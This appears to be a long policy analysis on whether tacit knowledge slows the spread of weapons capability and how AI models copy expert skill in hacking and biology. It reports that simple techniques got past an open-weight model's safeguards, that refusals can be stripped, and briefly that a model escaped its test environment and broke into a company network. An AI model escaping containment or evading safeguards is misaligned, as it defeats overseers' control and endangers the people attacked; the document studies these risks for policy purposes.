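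They also used the history of the countries that built the bomb after the United States. The first American bomb exploded in July 1945, a little over two years after the Los Alamos laboratory opened. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American design from its spies, and took four years to test a bomb after starting its full-scale effort in August 1945. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos during the war, decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952. If documents and general principles were enough, one might expect the later countries to have been much faster.

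These times are a poor measure of design skill, though. Each country also had to produce the nuclear material, which required large and expensive plants, and post-war Britain and the Soviet Union were both short of money and equipment. Knowledge of the bomb did not let other countries build one quickly, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the delay came from missing know-how.

A smaller American case fits the argument more closely. Alex Spelling, also reviewing the book in Eden and colleagues, recounts the government's attempt in the early 2000s to resume making a foam material for Trident missile warheads. Specialists had retired and priorities had changed since the end of the Cold War, and the attempt ran into technical problems and rising costs before the manufacturers eventually succeeded. A country with money, records and a working weapons complex had lost a skill and took some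 time to recover it. The recovery would presumably have taken much longer if all the people had gone and the whole complex had closed.

#### Three physicists with a library

The best-known evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi is the Nth Country Experiment, which the American weapons laboratory at Livermore ran from 1964 to 1967 to find out whether a country with a few competent physicists and no access to secrets could design a nuclear weapon. The laboratory hired three young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience. They worked two at a time and could use only published sources.

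The physicists put in about three person-years of work over two and a half years and produced a design on paper that the laboratory's experts judged would work. None of them had apprenticed with a weapons designer, so the judgement that MacKenzie and Spinardi described was not essential for a first, crude design. It may still be essential for the compact and reliable weapons that their interviewees spent careers designing.

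The experiment did not require the physicists to obtain nuclear material, make any parts or test anything. When they wanted to know how a test would turn out, they described it in writing, and specialists at the laboratory worked out the result and sent it back. A real group would have had to run its own tests, with its own mistakes, and could not have been so sure that the answers were right.

This arrangement is the closest case in the nuclear record to a knowledgeable adviser who communicates only in text. It suggests that able people can fairly quickly solve the parts of a weapons problem that can be written down or calculated when someone reliable tells them how their ideas would turn out. But the physicists had doctorates, so the result is not evidence about novices, and nobody asked them to build what they had designed.

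#### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a company that served a European uranium-enrichment firm. He took designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, back to Pakistan and helped to build its programme around them. From the late 1980s he and a network of foreign suppliers sold the technology to other countries, offering designs, parts, complete machines and advice on how to use them.

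Their customers did not do equally well. Libya began buying in 1997 and gave up its programme at the end of 2003 without having enriched any uranium. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that centrifuge equipment was still in its delivery crates because the Libyans had nobody who knew how to use it. Some parts were missing, and Libya lacked the industry and knowledge to make them. She says much the same happened in Iraq with centrifuge technology from a German supplier.

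Iran obtained its first designs and parts in 1987 and announced in 2006 that it had enriched uranium. North Korea, which already had an experienced nuclear workforce, showed visiting American scientists a modern centrifuge plant in 2010. Of the three countries that bought related technology from the network, two eventually built working plants and one got almost nothing from it.

The buyers' own scientists and industry probably explain much of the difference. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls this absorptive capacity, the ability to use outside help. The cases don't prove this explanation, because the three governments also differed in determination and in the pressure they faced from inspectors and other countries. But they are evidence against the idea that a package of designs, parts and advice works equally well for anyone who can pay. Alexander Montgomery, another of the reviewers in Eden and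 colleagues, has argued that foreign assistance can impede a nuclear programme.

### Secrecy, hidden successes and other objections

Nearly all the failed programmes were secret, badly run or both, and war or police action cut some of them short. The podcast's host raised a worry with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that if these groups failed because of poor managers, the next one might have a good one. She answered that secrecy itself pushes leaders towards bad choices, such as appointing people they trust over people who know the work and separating staff who need to talk to one another.

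That answer is persuasive for a programme with hundreds of employees, but less so for three or four people who know one another well, do not need to divide up the work and can talk freely. Such a group would avoid some of the problems secrecy causes, though it would also have fewer kinds of expertise.

Better-run programmes were also slow. Britain's bomb was a high priority for the government, and people with wartime experience led the work. The American biological programme was legal and could recruit from the best universities, although its management was fragmented and it had little political support. Secrecy and incompetence therefore can't explain all of the delay. Every programme in the record had some handicap besides a lack of skill, so nobody can say how long a lack of skill alone would have delayed one.

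#### What counts as success

Hymans complains that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book never makes clear when a programme has succeeded. She replies by pointing to a footnote that defines an effective weapon as one that "when delivered can produce mass casualty effects". By this standard the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, while Iraq, South Africa and Aum did not.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's definition of a weapon leaves out a good deal of harm. It excludes what escaped in the accident at Sverdlovsk, because that was still under development, though Hymans notes that the accident might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the city. He also observes that South Africa's programme did produce the poisons for assassinations that its masters mainly wanted. Her definition also excludes the 1984 attack in which followers of the religious leader Bhagwan Shree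 Rajneesh made hundreds of people in Oregon ill with salmonella.

In this literature, "failure" therefore usually means failure to build a weapon that could reliably kill large numbers of people. The record of delays applies to that goal and is much less reassuring about smaller attacks or an accident during an unfinished programme.

#### What outsiders may have missed

Outsiders have overlooked large programmes. According to Smithson, the modern Soviet programme employed about 65,000 people. The Sverdlovsk accident raised suspicions in the West, but no senior insider defected until 1989. Iraq admitted to making biological agents only in 1995, after four years of UN inspections. A small group that had succeeded and then done nothing would be even harder to find. An attack that killed many people would be hard to miss, so the lack of such attacks is better evidence than the lack of known stockpiles.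 But it reflects people's intentions as well as their abilities.

Scholars also disagree about how well the Soviet programme did. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that the programme produced no weapons based on genetically engineered agents in its last twenty years, despite enormous spending. Smithson, who has interviewed more than a hundred Soviet weapons scientists and also relies on defectors' accounts, reports that some engineered agents did reach the weapons stage. If Smithson is right, the largest programme in the record was slow and wasteful but less of a failure than *Barriers to Bioweapons* suggests. Montgomery argues that the programme was too disordered to be a good test of what genetic engineering could do for a better one.

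#### Few cases, and old ones

Five biological programmes are too few to support statistical conclusions. All five had ended or been broken up by the mid-1990s, and laboratory work has changed a great deal since then. Lynn Eden, who introduces the reviews, asks whether the argument about tacit knowledge will still hold for newer tools such as CRISPR gene editing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's answer to such questions is that new tools bring new problems, which users need skill to recognise and solve. That may well be true, but a tool can create problems and still save time overall, and no recent weapons programme is documented well enough to show which effect is larger.

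The age of the evidence matters less for the general finding that documents don't pass on everything their writers know. Collins found the same thing in civilian laboratories, where scientists did not risk execution for sharing what they knew. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes another civilian case, in which a Belgian researcher spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning one technique for virus research. His teachers were willing and there was no weapons secrecy, but although he mastered the technique there, he could not repeat it when he went home.

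#### What the record can support

The evidence is strongest on the limits of documents. No new team in these cases quickly produced a working mass-casualty weapon from documents alone. The Nth Country physicists came closest, but they produced only a design. Successful transfers usually involved experienced people, which is why Western governments paid former Soviet weapons scientists to stay in civilian work after 1991.

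There is also good reason to think that transferring a whole weapons capability took years even under favourable conditions, and that newcomers with relevant training learned faster than those without it. The evidence for both findings comes from successful programmes (Stepnogorsk, Vector and the British bomb) as well as failed ones.

The claim that skill is the greatest barrier to biological weapons is less certain. It may be correct, but the effects of limited skill in these cases cannot be separated from those of secrecy, poor management and interruptions, and these problems made one another worse. The cases also do not show that an untrained group could never succeed.

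The table gives approximate times from the start of serious work, or of training, to the result shown. Several include construction, the production of materials or political delays, so they do not measure learning alone.

| Case | Starting point | Approximate time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nth Country Experiment | New physics doctorates, published sources, answers from experts | 2.5 years | Design on paper |
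| Soviet bomb | Stolen American design | 4 years | Successful test |
| Anthrax weapon at Stepnogorsk | Documents, samples and staff from the original site | 5 years | Working weapon, changed from the original |
| Vector | Leading virologists, trained by weapons scientists | 5 years | Competence in weapons work |
| British bomb | Scientists with Los Alamos experience | Nearly 6 years | Successful test |
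| Aum Shinrikyo | Money, but no suitable expertise | 6 years | No working biological weapon |
| Libya and the Khan network | Designs, parts and advice, with little industry | 6 years | No enriched uranium |
| Iraq after the 1983 restart | Some trained scientists and imported equipment | 7 years | Ineffective weapons |
| American weapons physicists | Civilian physics training | 5 to 10 years | Competence in weapons work |
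| American biological programme | Leading scientists with no weapons experience | 20 years | Confidence in their agents, by their own account |

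## How a model's skill is copied, and how fast

The Soviet weapons programme needed about five years to transfer the know-how for one anthrax weapon between two of its own sites, even though it sent documents, samples and experienced people. A company can run a language model in a second building by sending a file there. The copy answers as well as the original as soon as it is running, without further training.

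### What a copy costs

Once a model's training has been paid for, running another copy can cost very little. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, built a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long attempt at about $85 for two closed models from Anthropic, compared with about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. These prices are per attempt, whether or not it succeeds. GLM-5.2 usually stalled about a third of the way through, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse.

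The price of a given level of skill also falls over time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that the price of the cheapest model matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about 60-fold in 45 months. That is roughly threefold a year. The fall has not been steady, and in August 2026 DeepSeek at least doubled its output price.

### Ways for more people to get the skill

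Most people use a copy of a model that stays on the developer's computers. The developer pays for training, and customers pay for what they use. Safeguards stay in place because every request passes through the developer, which can watch for misuse, close accounts and correct weaknesses as it finds them. The degree of protection depends on how well the developer recognises harmful requests.

When a developer releases a model's weights, it still pays for the training, but each user pays to run the model. Refusals trained into the model come with the weights, though users can often remove them. AISI points out that the developer permanently loses monitoring and account checks, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. The safeguards on recent open-weight models were barely an obstacle in AISI's own tests. Anthropic found much the same with GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Simple techniques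 got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM, but its findings agree with AISI's.

Open weights also have benefits. Hospitals and companies can run the model without sending data to anyone, and some kinds of safety research require access to the weights.

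A thief who steals a closed model's weights pays to run the model but not to train it. The safeguards are then as weak as those of an open-weight model, although only one group gains the skill unless the thief publishes the weights. There is little public evidence on theft, and the best-known case was a leak. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. The lack of known thefts is only slightly reassuring, because a government that had stolen a model would have strong reason to keep it secret.

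Developers can also copy skill by training one model on another's answers, which is called distillation. They routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold a total of more than 16 million exchanges with it. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee the same month.

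In distillation, the original developer has paid to create the skill, and the imitator pays to query the developer's model and train its own. Anthropic says this takes a fraction of the time and money that independent development would. It also expects the copy to lack the original's safeguards, since an imitator has no need to copy the refusals.

It is hard to tell how much the three companies gained. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for just over 150,000. Anthropic says that the rapid progress of such companies depends "in significant part" on American models, but gives no measurement. It also has a commercial interest, and Fortune (2026) notes doubts about where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. The exchanges Anthropic describes were mostly about coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, so they are evidence that commercially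 valuable skills spread this way, but not that anyone has copied a model's knowledge of biology.

### Training a new model as costs fall

A group can also train its own model, and training gets cheaper every year. The group pays the whole cost, and the model has only the safeguards the group chooses to add.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the trend with a simple model. A developer spends an amount of money *i* on computing and gets a model with performance *p*:

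*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *f*ₕ is the amount of computation the money buys, and *f*ₐ is the performance developers can get from that much computation. Both improve over time, as chips deliver more computation per dollar and researchers find better training methods.

This has two consequences. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more groups can afford it. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model each year. This also helps the biggest spenders, so they are likely to reach any dangerous capability first, and others reach it later.

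The access effect matters more for misuse. If a harmful task takes a certain level of skill, anyone who can afford a model at that level has enough skill for the task, even if the leading companies' models are far better. Those better models reduce the danger only if somebody can use them for defence. Pilz and colleagues think this may work in cybersecurity, where a stronger model could find weaknesses before attackers do, but they warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker.

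#### How fast the cost falls

Estimating the speed requires a way to compare models tested on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models on one scale by combining results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Using this scale, the paper estimates that the computation needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year.

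At that rate, a capability that cost $100 million to train would cost about $17 million (100/6) after one year and about $2.8 million (100/36) after two.

The result depends heavily on the rate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of threefold a year, which brings the cost to $33 million after one year and $11 million after two. The same paper estimates that chips give about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year. Combining the two older figures gives about $26 million and $6.6 million. Even at the slowest of these rates, the cost falls by almost nine tenths in two years.

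All these figures cover the computing for a training run, but not salaries, data or failed experiments. Leading companies also keep some of their best methods secret, so outsiders may not get the full improvement. Pilz and colleagues add that training a large model is a difficult engineering task and requires talented researchers. Building a model therefore depends on scarce skill, much of it presumably tacit, just as building a weapon does. But once somebody has released the weights, others can use the model without that skill.

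#### An invented comparison with apprenticeship

Suppose a field has 10 experts, each expert trains two others every five years, and nobody retires or dies. There would be 30 experts after five years and 90 after ten. That is growth of only about 25% a year, even though these experts train people faster than the average American engineering professor produces PhDs. The ninetieth expert would also take about as much of a teacher's time to train as the eleventh.

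One calculation gives a number of people and the other a price, and neither is a forecast. The price is very unlikely to fall sixfold a year for ten years, which would bring the $100 million model down to less than two dollars. But even a few years at that rate would let far more groups afford a model than apprenticeship could train in the same time.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

For most people who want a model without safeguards, the cheapest option is to wait for somebody to release one. The open-weight lag is how long they have to wait after a closed model reaches the skill level they want.

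Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when a closed model first matched it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with a general index that combines many tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results from its own general index, and Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, use a version of that index restricted to cybersecurity. AISI uses its own hacking tests. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares both general and hacking ability in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

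| Source and date | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
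| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of the lag vary partly because researchers test different skills. When Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026, the model was 95 days behind on Raschka's index. But Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% in a joint British and American test of hacking that July, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. CAISI found the opposite pattern for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from February 2026 on hacking but an older one, from December 2025, overall. The lag on a particular skill probably depends on what each developer has trained its model to do.

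The estimated lag also depends on the kind of test. AISI's figure of 4 months comes from 70 short tasks, and its figure of nearly 7 months comes from long attacks on simulated networks. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. Lee and Barry's figure also needs some caution because, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief*, some scores on the cybersecurity index come from only a few tests.

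The lag also changes from day to day. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open-weight model had come out in those 29 days. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind on 3 December. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and says their developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

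Two other problems affect nearly all these comparisons. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a given score often does so with a little luck. Since researchers usually test more closed models than open ones, this luck may make the lag look longer than it is. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to track the lag over several years with one fixed set of benchmarks.

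These figures also measure only how long ago closed models first reached the level that open-weight models have reached now. Open-weight models may take a different amount of time to catch up with today's best closed models, particularly after a sudden advance. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and in July AISI could not say whether open-weight models would soon follow. But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, found that an open-weight model released in November did about as well on three new simulated networks as a leading closed model from June. That is a lag of about five months, and AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held.

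#### Whether anyone has measured the lag for biology

Nobody appears to have published an open-weight lag for biology, and AISI says explicitly that its hacking results support no conclusions about other abilities.

The closest evidence is in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. The model got 91.4% right on a set of difficult written questions in biology, chemistry and physics, while three leading American models scored between 90.9% and 95.5%. On a set of science-olympiad problems, it scored 74.5%, against 79% to 83% for the American models. The gap on written science looks small, although it is hard to tell which model is better from a test on which they all score above 90%. Neither set covers laboratory work, and biology is only part of each.

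CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models. The test measured whether the model would answer, not whether its answers were correct, so the result is evidence of weak safeguards but can't be used to estimate the lag.

### Hacking, where nobody needs skilled hands

Hacking shows what cheap copying can do when a task involves no manual work. Attacking a computer system consists of reading, writing and running code, so a model with suitable software can do much of the work itself, and it usually finds out within seconds whether a step has worked. In laboratory biology, software alone can't do the bench work, and it takes longer to find out whether a step has worked.

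Models have improved quickly at this work. AISI found that in 2023 they could complete tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience, and that in 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years' experience. The price is also low. In a controlled test reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. AI researchers ran the test, so it is better evidence of the cost of expert work than of what a beginner could achieve.

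#### What less skilled offenders have done

Public evidence about real offenders is weaker. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that works in cyber defence, lists several recent intrusions that AI carried out with little human help. They include a large spying campaign in 2025 and attacks on government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026, which it attributes to suspected Chinese actors. In another case, in July 2026, a model escaped from its test environment and broke into a company's network. These cases are good evidence that AI can do a specialist's work, but none involved an unskilled criminal, so they don't show that beginners are using it this way.

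In August 2025, Anthropic described a case in which someone in Britain had used Claude to build ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and was selling it online for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written or repaired the essential parts without the model, though this is one company's reading of its own records. Criminals with little skill could already buy ransomware from specialists, but now an unskilled person could also supply it.

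The sharpest public disagreement is about how much harm open-weight models do. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, argued in the autumn of 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had been open-weight from the start. Anthropic had released that model, one of the two behind the April jump, only to selected defenders. Lambert's evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and, more than a month later, there was little public sign of serious damage.

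Within weeks, companies and researchers disclosed a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, and a large cryptocurrency exchange stopped withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely keeps to the original view but admits to being nervous about it. The events don't settle the argument, because defenders are often the first to find the flaws that get disclosed, and thieves were robbing cryptocurrency exchanges long before these models existed.

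#### What still holds offenders back

Finding a weakness is only one step in an attack. Lambert uses the Firefox test as an example, since a criminal with a working attack would still have to get victims to visit a hostile website. The criminal would also have to make money from the attack and avoid arrest. Models help less with these problems, which depend on other people.

Tests may also make attacks look easier than they are. AISI's simulated networks had known weaknesses and, in the July tests, no defenders. GLM-5.2 still stalled, and AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing during a long task. A skilled user could often help with either problem, but a beginner might not know which one had occurred.

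#### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview let trusted organisations find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software before attackers had anything similar. They had this head start because of the open-weight lag, and some policy writers call it an adaptation buffer. Open-weight models also help defenders, especially small organisations that could not get early access to the best closed models. Lambert argues open-weight models provide balance for this reason.

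A software fix is also easy to copy, so a defender who finds a flaw can protect millions of people with one update. But the update protects only those who install it, and an attacker needs just one system whose owner has not. Biological defence is usually slower. A model might help to design a vaccine in days, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to each person. This is one reason to doubt that the balance between attackers and defenders in hacking, whatever it turns out to be, will also hold in biology.

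### What limits copying

Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running it takes chips. Mozilla finds that the best model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the overall leader on a general index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below. Smaller models are improving too, and in August 2025 Epoch AI found that those able to run on consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less before.

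Chips are also unevenly spread. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. This limits a government that wants to run a million copies much more than a person who wants to run one, because one person can rent enough computing power for a few dollars. The limit is loosening, since the AI computing power added each quarter doubles about every nine months.

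Running a large model well takes some skill too. In a survey conducted for Mozilla, 27% of 1,411 developers named the cost of computing as a major difficulty with open models, 23% named the complexity of setup, and only 17% complained that the models were not good enough. Most of them were building products that had to work reliably for many users, though, and someone with a single project can tolerate far more trouble.

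The weights are only part of a working system. Booz Allen argues that assessments of the danger should consider a model together with its software tools and its freedom to act without approval. Someone who downloads a hacking model can also download much of that software. In biology, the most important tools include laboratories and trained staff, which nobody can copy.

Every copy shares the original's gaps, including any know-how that secrecy kept out of the training text. Developers can also leave material out on purpose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot did this with hacking data before it released the model. An apprentice who leaves a laboratory keeps learning from failures, but a downloaded model's weights stay the same until someone trains it further. It can still look up newer information if the user connects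 it to the internet.

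## Expert knowledge that models can put into words

Copying a model spreads expert skill only if the model has that skill. Collins's account predicts that relational tacit knowledge, which people could state but usually don't, is the first kind that a text-only model should be able to pass on. Much of the published testing of this is in biology, where researchers have given models written laboratory problems, compared novices who had models with novices who had only the web, and asked trained biologists to write plans.

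### How a model picks up unwritten know-how

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. The journal articles in that collection have the same sort of gaps Collins found in the laser papers. But the collection also includes theses, equipment manuals, lecture notes and old forum threads, where people often write down relational knowledge by accident. A newcomer complains that something doesn't work, and somebody who has done the job for years replies with a fact they would never have thought to put in an article. A stranger who needs that reply might never find it, but a model trained on thousands of them can learn which complaints tend to go with which causes.

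A TEA laser builder who had followed the circuit diagram correctly but whose laser still didn't work could have described the problem to a model, and the reply might have led them to check the length of the wire. The builder would not have needed to know the word "inductance". Search engines work best for people who already know the right terms, which beginners often don't know.

Conversation also helps when an expert can't tell which fact a learner is missing. The user says what they did and what happened, the model offers some likely causes, and the user rules a few out and asks again. This depends on the user noticing the detail that matters. A builder who thinks wire length is irrelevant won't mention it unless asked.

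More than a dozen specialists tried this kind of questioning on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic first released only to selected defenders. In the system card, the testing report published with the model, Anthropic says the specialists consistently praised the model's ability to compress weeks of reading across several fields into one session. Several independently concluded that it helps most where the user knows least. One warned that this impression may be partly false, because people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field.

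### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known attempt to measure this kind of knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Dozens of virologists with doctorates wrote its 322 questions, which are mostly about what to do when laboratory work goes wrong. They aimed for problems that people learn to solve through practice and that are hard to look up.

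Each question comes with several statements, and an answer is marked correct only if it selects all the true statements and no false ones. Zhang and colleagues, who used the test in their trial of novices, report that questions have four to ten statements. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 (6%) and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024.

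Virologists got about 22% of the questions right, even though they could use the internet and the questions were in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of the time, got 43.8% and outscored 94% of the virologists. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices who had only the web and up to an hour and a half per question got 5.1%, about what guessing would give on the shortest questions. Their low score is good evidence that the answers were hard to look up.

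The comparison with experts is less fair than it seems, because they had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues, as many scientists would do first. The result shows that a model can beat a specialist working alone and in a hurry, not how it compares with a good laboratory group.

Any such test is also limited to know-how that people can put into words, because someone has to write each question and its marked answer. It can include relational knowledge but not a skill that nobody can state. The same limit applies to an earlier set of questions that OpenAI described as testing tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI's *GPT-4o*, the system card for a model released in 2024, reports a score of 69% on that set, with ten answers pooled for each question.

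### Scores in late 2026

Models have improved a good deal since o3. SecureBio, a research organisation that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. The model scored about 61% on the virology test, against an expert baseline of 21.6% (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). It scored about the same on a newer version of the test that SecureBio designed to be harder to pass with test-taking shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of the result. SecureBio excluded questions that the model refused to answer, so the scores measure what the model knows. Because of those refusals, a member of the public would get less help from it.

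The all-or-nothing marking makes the gap between people and models look larger than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that every question had five statements and that each was a separate judgement. With a score of *s*, the probability of being right about any one statement would then be the fifth root of *s*. The table uses the expert score from Zhang and colleagues, whose novices answered 60 questions. The figure for Mythos Preview comes from *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card.

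| Who answered | Questions fully right | Single statements right, if each question had five |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the web | 5.1% | 55% |
| Virologists with the web | 22.2% | 74% |
| Novices with 2025 models | 27.7% | 77% |
| o3 alone (2025) | 43.8% | 85% |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone (spring 2026) | 57.4% | 89% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra alone (November 2026) | About 61% | 91% |

On this assumption, the virologists got about one statement in four wrong, and GPT-6.2 Astra about one in eleven. That difference is still large, but smaller than "nearly three times the experts' score" suggests.

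Progress on these tests has become uneven. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored higher on three of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks than any model it had tested before. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra gained about three percentage points on the virology test and improved slightly on a test about human pathogens, but it scored lower on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised biological knowledge. SecureBio found no distinct jump in performance.

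Part of the reason may be that models are nearing the highest scores the tests allow. Experts make mistakes when they write questions, and a model can't get full marks if some of the official answers are wrong. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* reports that Anthropic had to drop four questions from a new benchmark because of flawed wording. The remaining questions included 23 that no expert who tried them could solve, and Anthropic could not say whether those were very hard or impossible.

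#### How developers rate their models

Developers use such scores, along with other tests, to decide how dangerous a model could be. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models High for biology and chemistry. In *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI gave an earlier product the same rating, which it defined as meaning that a model can meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the product could do this and was applying the rating as a precaution. A High rating can therefore mean only that OpenAI couldn't rule out the danger.

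Anthropic's lower threshold is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and its higher threshold is for models that could help make new weapons capable of far more damage than past catastrophes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models judges that they can give the first kind of help but cannot replace rare expert talent.

Two outside experts in pandemic science, quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reached a similar view of GPT-6.2 Astra. They found it weak at open-ended thinking about new threats. Testers of Mythos Preview also found that model much better at bringing together published work than at producing new ideas. These findings fit Collins and Thorne's argument that models trained on text lag behind people at the frontier, but they offer little reassurance where existing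 work is enough for misuse.

### Novices with a model

A model that can answer a question correctly may still not help a novice to do so. Zhang and colleagues' trial tested whether several leading models of 2025 helped novices. Across the eight sets of problems, novices with models gave 4.16 times as many right answers per wrong answer as novices with only the web (odds ratio, 95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This was a big effect, with adjusted accuracy rising roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%, though most answers were still wrong.

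Novices with models did better than novices with only the web on seven of the eight sets. They scored 41.3% against 10.4% on the test about human pathogens, and 77.8% against 16.7% on one programming task. They also kept improving on most sets as they worked, while the web-only novices' scores hardly changed. One would expect this if conversation gradually draws out knowledge that a search does not.

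The exception was a long virology problem, on which novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers had given everyone the key published paper for this problem. If models mostly help by finding and combining scattered information, they should help less when somebody has already found it, so the exception supports the theory. The support is weak because the researchers accidentally omitted a required part of the participants' instructions and the models sometimes refused to answer.

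Expert scores were available for four of the sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three. The novices scored 27.7% against the experts' 22.2% on the virology test, and 41.3% against 31.0% on human pathogens. The experts did better in molecular biology, with 32.5% against 25.3%. The novices had far more time than the experts, and experts given an hour and a half might have closed some of the gap. But time alone can't explain the result, because novices with only the web had just as much time and did badly.

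Only the ten participants from outside science and technology answered the written sets, a small sample of novices. Some participants in the trial also had experience testing or prompting language models, which most people lack.

The researchers also looked for signs that safeguards had hindered participants, and 89.6% of the participants with models gave no indication of difficulty. They take this as evidence that the safeguards hardly worked. This measure is fairly indirect because it relies on what people chose to mention, and a test question differs from an open request for help with a weapon.

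### When the user is the bottleneck

Novices working with the models often did worse than the models did on their own. In molecular biology, a model alone scored 49.2%, while the novices scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical biology research, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%.

One reason is that novices couldn't tell which answers to trust. Most (83.1%) tried to check the models' answers, and about half (51.9%) expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. But someone with no training in biology has little knowledge to check them against. Marking was all-or-nothing, so a novice who changed one correct statement out of five lost all the marks for that question. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

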